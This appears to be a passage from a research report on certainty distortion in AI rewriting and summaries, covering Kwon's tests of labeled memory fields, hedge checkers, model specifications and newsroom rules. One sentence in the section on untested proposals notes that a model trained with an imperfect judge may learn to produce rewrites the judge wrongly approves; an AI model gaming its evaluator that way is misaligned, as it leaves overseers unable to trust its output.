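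The other three explanations are compatible with both findings. A model that has learned to make flat statements, whether from news or from human preferences, can understand a hedge and still drop it in text of any length. The academic abstracts are evidence against news as the main source. GPT-5.4's caution in the news task is evidence against a simple version of the preference explanation, since that model was presumably trained on human preferences too.

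The table separates what experiments have established from what researchers have only proposed.

| Explanation | Shown by experiment | Still only proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor recognition | GPT-4 often mislabeled possible events | that models overlook hedges while writing |
| Prior knowledge | fact-checking makes models deny a user's false belief | that it changes certainty in ordinary rewriting |
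| Shortening | nothing yet, only a correlation | that models treat hedges as dispensable |
| Genre | a request for news style increases distortion | that models learned this from flat text |
| Preference training | reward models and some LLM judges mark down uncertainty | that this training removes hedges from rewrites |

The most likely explanation is that models learn a general tendency in training to make plain, fluent assertions, and follow it unless the task makes marking certainty a priority. This fits the partial success of prompts that ask models to keep the source's hedges, but it doesn't establish which stage of training is responsible.

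Even this account leaves out errors in the other direction. Models weakened many findings even when instructed to preserve certainty. Rewording may cause part of the distortion, since few substitutes for a hedge have exactly the same strength.

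## What reduces the loss?

Telling a model to keep the source's hedges takes almost no effort, but with that instruction about 40 percent of rewritten scientific findings still differed in certainty from the originals. Developers can also change the format in which a note records a claim's status or check each rewrite against its source, and researchers have tested both methods on a small scale. Training models on rewrites that keep the source's certainty is another option, but for rewriting it is still only a proposal.

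### A labeled field or a parenthesis?

A memory system shortens what it stores, and words in parentheses look easy to cut. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether a claim's status survives better in a labeled field than in parentheses. Kwon wrote 60 claims about subjects such as office projects, medicine and news, each in two forms. For example, one form of the claim that a patient is allergic to penicillin ended with two labeled lines, "SOURCE: the patient's adult son" and "CERTAINTY: reported, not confirmed against records". The other form put the same information in parentheses after the claim.

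Each trial had three steps:

1. Kwon mixed the note with seven unrelated ones, such as the new time of a meeting.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortened all eight notes to at most 25 words in total, or 12 in a harder version.
3. A model that saw only the claim and the shortened text judged whether the text presented the claim as fact, presented it with some qualification, or left it out.

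Three repeats gave 360 trials for each form on each model. Haiku kept the status in 30.3 percent of trials with labeled fields and 14.4 percent with parentheses. Sonnet kept it in 56.1 percent with labeled fields and 40.8 percent with parentheses. With Haiku, the labeled form did better on 37 claims and worse on 2. With Sonnet, it did better on 30 and worse on 8. The two forms tied on the remaining claims.

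These percentages count a claim that vanished altogether as a failure. Haiku's results look different when the two kinds of loss are separate:

| Outcome in 360 trials | Labeled field | Parentheses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| claim kept with its status | 109 | 52 |
| claim kept as plain fact | 52 | 80 |
| claim dropped | 199 | 228 |
| status kept, as a share of the claims kept | 68 percent | 39 percent |

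The last row is the most useful for judging the danger, because a dropped claim can't mislead anyone. Labels cut the share of surviving claims that were restated as plain fact from 61 to 32 percent. Sonnet dropped whole claims about equally often with both forms, so its gain came almost entirely from keeping the qualification more often.

Limits of 25 and 12 words are severe for eight notes. When the models had more room, the labels made little difference because the models needed to cut less.

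To check the result, Kwon wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before running the test again on Haiku. The status survived in 28.6 percent of trials with labels and 13.1 percent with parentheses, and the labeled form did better on 38 claims and worse on 1. The difference is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of claims, although claims written by someone else would have been a stronger test. Kwon also checked 50 of the shortened texts by hand and reached the same result as the model on 43.

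### Does the extra length matter?

The labeled form is a little longer than the one in parentheses, so the models may have kept the status because it took up more space. Kwon therefore compared four more forms. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of trials in which the status survived.

| Change | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| adding labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
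| removing the parentheses | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| using full sentences instead of short phrases | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| adding words unrelated to the claim's status | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Extra length didn't help either model. It may not have hurt Sonnet, since the first scoring method showed a loss of 10.3 points but a second, based on word lists, showed a gain of 5.8.

Labels helped on both models. Full sentences were the most useful change on Haiku but barely helped on Sonnet, so a developer who tested only one model would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. Kwon advises stating the status explicitly and testing the format on the model that will use it.

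Notes written entirely in full sentences, such as "Arden has bought Corvo. This came from industry talk. It is unconfirmed", did about as well as the labeled record on both models, though the test was too small to show that the two are equally good. People who write notes by hand can therefore probably do without labels, but labels let a simple program check whether each field has an entry.

Restoring a lost hedge in parentheses doesn't seem to help. In a pilot with ten notes, a program found eight that had lost their status and prompted the model to restore it. This used 23.4 percent more input and didn't change any of the final results, mostly because the next round of shortening removed the restored words.

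### A record for the Arden rumor

Kwon's recommended record has four fields. For the rumor about Arden, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| CLAIM | Arden has bought Corvo |
| SOURCE | talk in the industry, nobody identifiable |
| CERTAINTY | rumor |
| AS_OF | December 1, 2026 |

The last three fields resemble the source, factuality label and time in a FactBank record, although Kwon's date is when the claim held and FactBank's is when the source took its position. For a rumor, the only date available is usually when someone heard it.

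The CERTAINTY field can be "asserted", "hedged", "rumor" or "unverified". None of these values marks an event as planned, so for a signed agreement the model has to state the plan in the claim itself, as in "Arden has agreed to buy Corvo". If it writes "Arden has bought Corvo" and marks it "asserted", the record is wrong even though every field is filled in.

Kwon compares the record to languages with obligatory evidentials, such as Tariana, which uses suffixes to mark how the speaker knows something. A required SOURCE field does the same job in a stored note, because an empty field is obvious, whereas a model can delete "reportedly" from an English sentence without leaving a gap. Developers can also constrain a model's output to include every field.

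A required field can still be filled in wrongly, just as a Tariana speaker has to choose a suffix but can choose the wrong one. Kwon's checking program can't guarantee a correct entry either. It rejects a record marked "asserted" if it finds a hedge in the original, and it rejects an empty source or date field if the original gave that information. But it would miss a rumor marked "asserted" if the original used a phrase that isn't on the program's list of hedges.

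### When sources disagree

Labels helped least with claims on which two sources conflicted. On Sonnet, they made almost no difference to the seven claims of this kind. In one, the sales team said the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, but the account plan listed Berlin. The record had only one SOURCE field, so both sources had to fit into a single phrase.

This is a serious weakness for news, where a rumor and a denial often arrive together. Kwon suggests a format with room for more than one source but has not tested it. FactBank already works this way, with a separate entry for each source's position:

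| Source | Position on "Arden has bought Corvo" | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| talk in the industry | says it happened, unconfirmed | December 1, 2026 |
| Arden | denies it | December 3, 2026 |

Storing a note's status also doesn't mean that an agent will act on it. In Kwon's access-control tests, expressing doubt in the sentence itself worked better than putting a label beside it. A sensible design might store the status in fields and write it back into a sentence when an agent needs the note, but nobody seems to have tested the two steps together.

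### Nine withdrawn claims

Kwon lists nine claims from earlier drafts that proved wrong or unsupported, including three that had been the paper's main claim. One draft claimed that the labels did not make the difference, and another that the schema helped most where the model was worst at shortening. Kwon has also withdrawn the idea that a model is more likely to drop the labeled form because of its length.

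Two of the errors came from a first test with only ten claims, all about office work. Labels had an advantage of just 3.7 points in that test, and Kwon concluded that the advantage disappeared in a stricter analysis and depended on the model family. With 60 claims, the advantage was about 15 points on both models. In some early runs, a fault in the scoring program also discarded answers in which the judge had quoted two signs of doubt, which inflated the advantage from 4.0 to 9.3 points.

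Few papers report their mistakes this fully, which makes the result that held up more believable. But one person designed the tests, wrote the claims and did the hand checks, and both models come from Anthropic. Even with these limits, the labeled record is worth trying because it takes little effort.

### Checking a draft before release

A program can also compare a rewrite with its source and hold back the rewrite if a hedge or attribution is missing. In a trial of FACTWASH, the word-list checker from an earlier section, Kwon gave the memory product mem0 the remark "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". mem0 stored that she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", omitting that this was a rumor and adding a made-up date. The checker flagged five of the eight notes that mem0 made from hearsay, and one of the five it made from confident statements.

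The main drawback is false alarms. About a quarter of the flags on conversational notes were wrong, as were about two thirds of those on business email. In a collection of news summaries, the checker would have blocked 37.5 percent of the sentences that three human annotators had all accepted. The annotators were looking for factual errors, so some of those sentences may have lost a hedge. But a short news summary can often drop "according to the AP" without misleading anyone, and the checker can't detect when the attribution matters. Kwon recommends having a person review the flagged notes instead of blocking them automatically.

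Checks against outside sources are slower and less suited to this problem. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that splits a summary into claims and collects evidence from the article, Wikipedia and a web search. Two models score how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim, and a third rewrites any claim whose average score is above 0.5.

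The test used 100 summaries, 57 of which contained a planted error such as a wrong name or date. The system left the correct summaries alone and raised the average factuality score of the others from 67 to 69 out of 100, taking about a minute per summary. Three human raters saw a bigger improvement in a sample of 50, from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. That improvement is hard to explain, because the system changed only a small fraction of the summaries in the main test. If it edited one in ten of the sample, the edited summaries would have had to gain 3.6 points on average, out of a possible 4.

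None of the planted errors was a lost hedge, and the method would probably miss many lost hedges. "Arden may buy Corvo" doesn't contradict "Arden will buy Corvo", so the score could easily stay below 0.5. The system also reads only the first 2,000 characters of the article, and the caveats in a news story may come near the end.

Asking a model to correct its own draft doesn't seem to be enough. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human raters found the human summaries more faithful to the source, even when the models were prompted to correct themselves. The study didn't score certainty separately.

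### Untested proposals

Belem and colleagues suggest having a model write several versions and letting a second model reject any that change the source's certainty. If 40 percent of versions were distorted and each attempt were independent, the chance that all of three attempts failed would be

0.4³ = 0.064

or about 6 percent. The real figure would be higher, because a sentence that is hard to paraphrase once is likely to be hard the next time, and because the judge sometimes accepts a bad version. The method would also cost at least three times as much as a single rewrite. Still, it looks promising enough to test.

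They also propose showing the model examples of good rewrites in the prompt, training it on such examples, or training it with a reward that falls when a rewrite changes the source's certainty. The closest evidence is the work in which fine-tuning taught small models to match their own hedges to their confidence. This suggests that models could also learn to keep a source's hedges, though that is a different skill. A reward also needs a judge, and a model trained with an imperfect judge may learn to write rewrites that the judge wrongly approves.

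### What AI companies ask of their models

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells them to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to do so more explicitly when an error could do serious harm. It lists outdated information and predictions about the future among the causes of uncertainty. By default, models should use phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. These phrases sound natural in conversation, but they leave users to guess the odds, as Sherman Kent's readers had to.

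This guidance covers a model's uncertainty about its own answers. A model could follow it closely and still change a newspaper's "may" to "will" in a summary.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the document in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The rules are goals that models don't always meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the document "a north star" and presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it.

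In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation. In the prompts for the first Claude 4 models, in May 2025, the company told Claude that it can't know about events after its training data end, and that it should neither agree with nor deny claims about them. That is the right answer when Claude can't search. But such rules don't guarantee the behavior, since Claude still began by denying Maduro's capture in January 2026.

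### What newsrooms require

Journalists have had rules for this much longer. The *Associated Press Stylebook* tells reporters to name the source of an allegation, such as an indictment or a public official, and not to use "alleged" as a routine qualifier. It also warns about where the word is placed. "The director attended the alleged meeting" casts doubt on whether the meeting happened, while "the director allegedly attended the meeting" casts doubt only on the director's attendance. A rewrite that moves the word changes the accusation, and a checker that only looks for "alleged" or "allegedly" would miss the change.

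Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, journalists should normally attribute claims they can't corroborate and be open about what they don't know. An AI summary that removes the attribution from such a claim therefore breaks the rule the journalist was working under.

Newsrooms mostly rely on human review for AI-written text. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material. When the BBC began a trial of AI-written bullet-point summaries in 2025, it had journalists check and edit each one before publication. An editor who knows the story can catch errors that a word list misses, such as the omission of the word "warrant". But reviewing every summary takes staff time, and it isn't possible for alerts that a phone generates privately for its owner.

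### When caution goes too far

Hedging everything would avoid certainty inflation, but it would also misinform readers. "A total solar eclipse may cross southern Spain on August 2, 2027" makes a safe prediction sound doubtful. Belem and colleagues warn that certainty deflation can obscure well-supported conclusions. A patient who reads that a proven treatment "might possibly help" could decide not to take it.

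Needless caveats also annoy users. In March 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", citing feedback from users. OpenAI was apparently trying to reduce both excessive caution and excessive assertion. Microsoft likewise lists both overly certain and overly uncertain language as pitfalls in its design guidance, and advises designers to match the wording to how well the system performs.

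Vague wording doesn't reliably make readers cautious. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that some climate forecasts were so imprecise that readers inferred more confidence than the scientists intended.

How much a model should hedge depends on how bad a confident error is. The Model Spec of October 2025 ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It doesn't say how far apart they are. Suppose they are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. The average scores are:

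- confident answer: 4p
- hedged answer: 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- no answer: 2

A confident answer, a hedge and silence all score the same at p = 0.5. The confident answer scores highest above that, and silence scores highest below it. With evenly spaced scores, a hedge is therefore never the single best choice.

Suppose a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead of earning 0, as it might when someone is about to sell shares. The confident answer then averages 4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4, which beats the hedged answer only when p is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. The model should hedge when p is between 50 and 83 percent. So a "probably" that would be clutter in a trivia answer can be essential in investment advice.

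These scores apply to a model's own answers. When a model summarizes someone else's text, it should keep the original hedges and add none, regardless of its own confidence.

Good wording also limits doubt to what is uncertain. "Reports suggest that Arden may potentially be moving toward a possible purchase of Corvo" has four hedges, and the reader still can't tell what has happened. "Arden has agreed to buy Corvo, but regulators have not yet approved the sale" states the agreement as fact and identifies what is still undecided, without any hedges.
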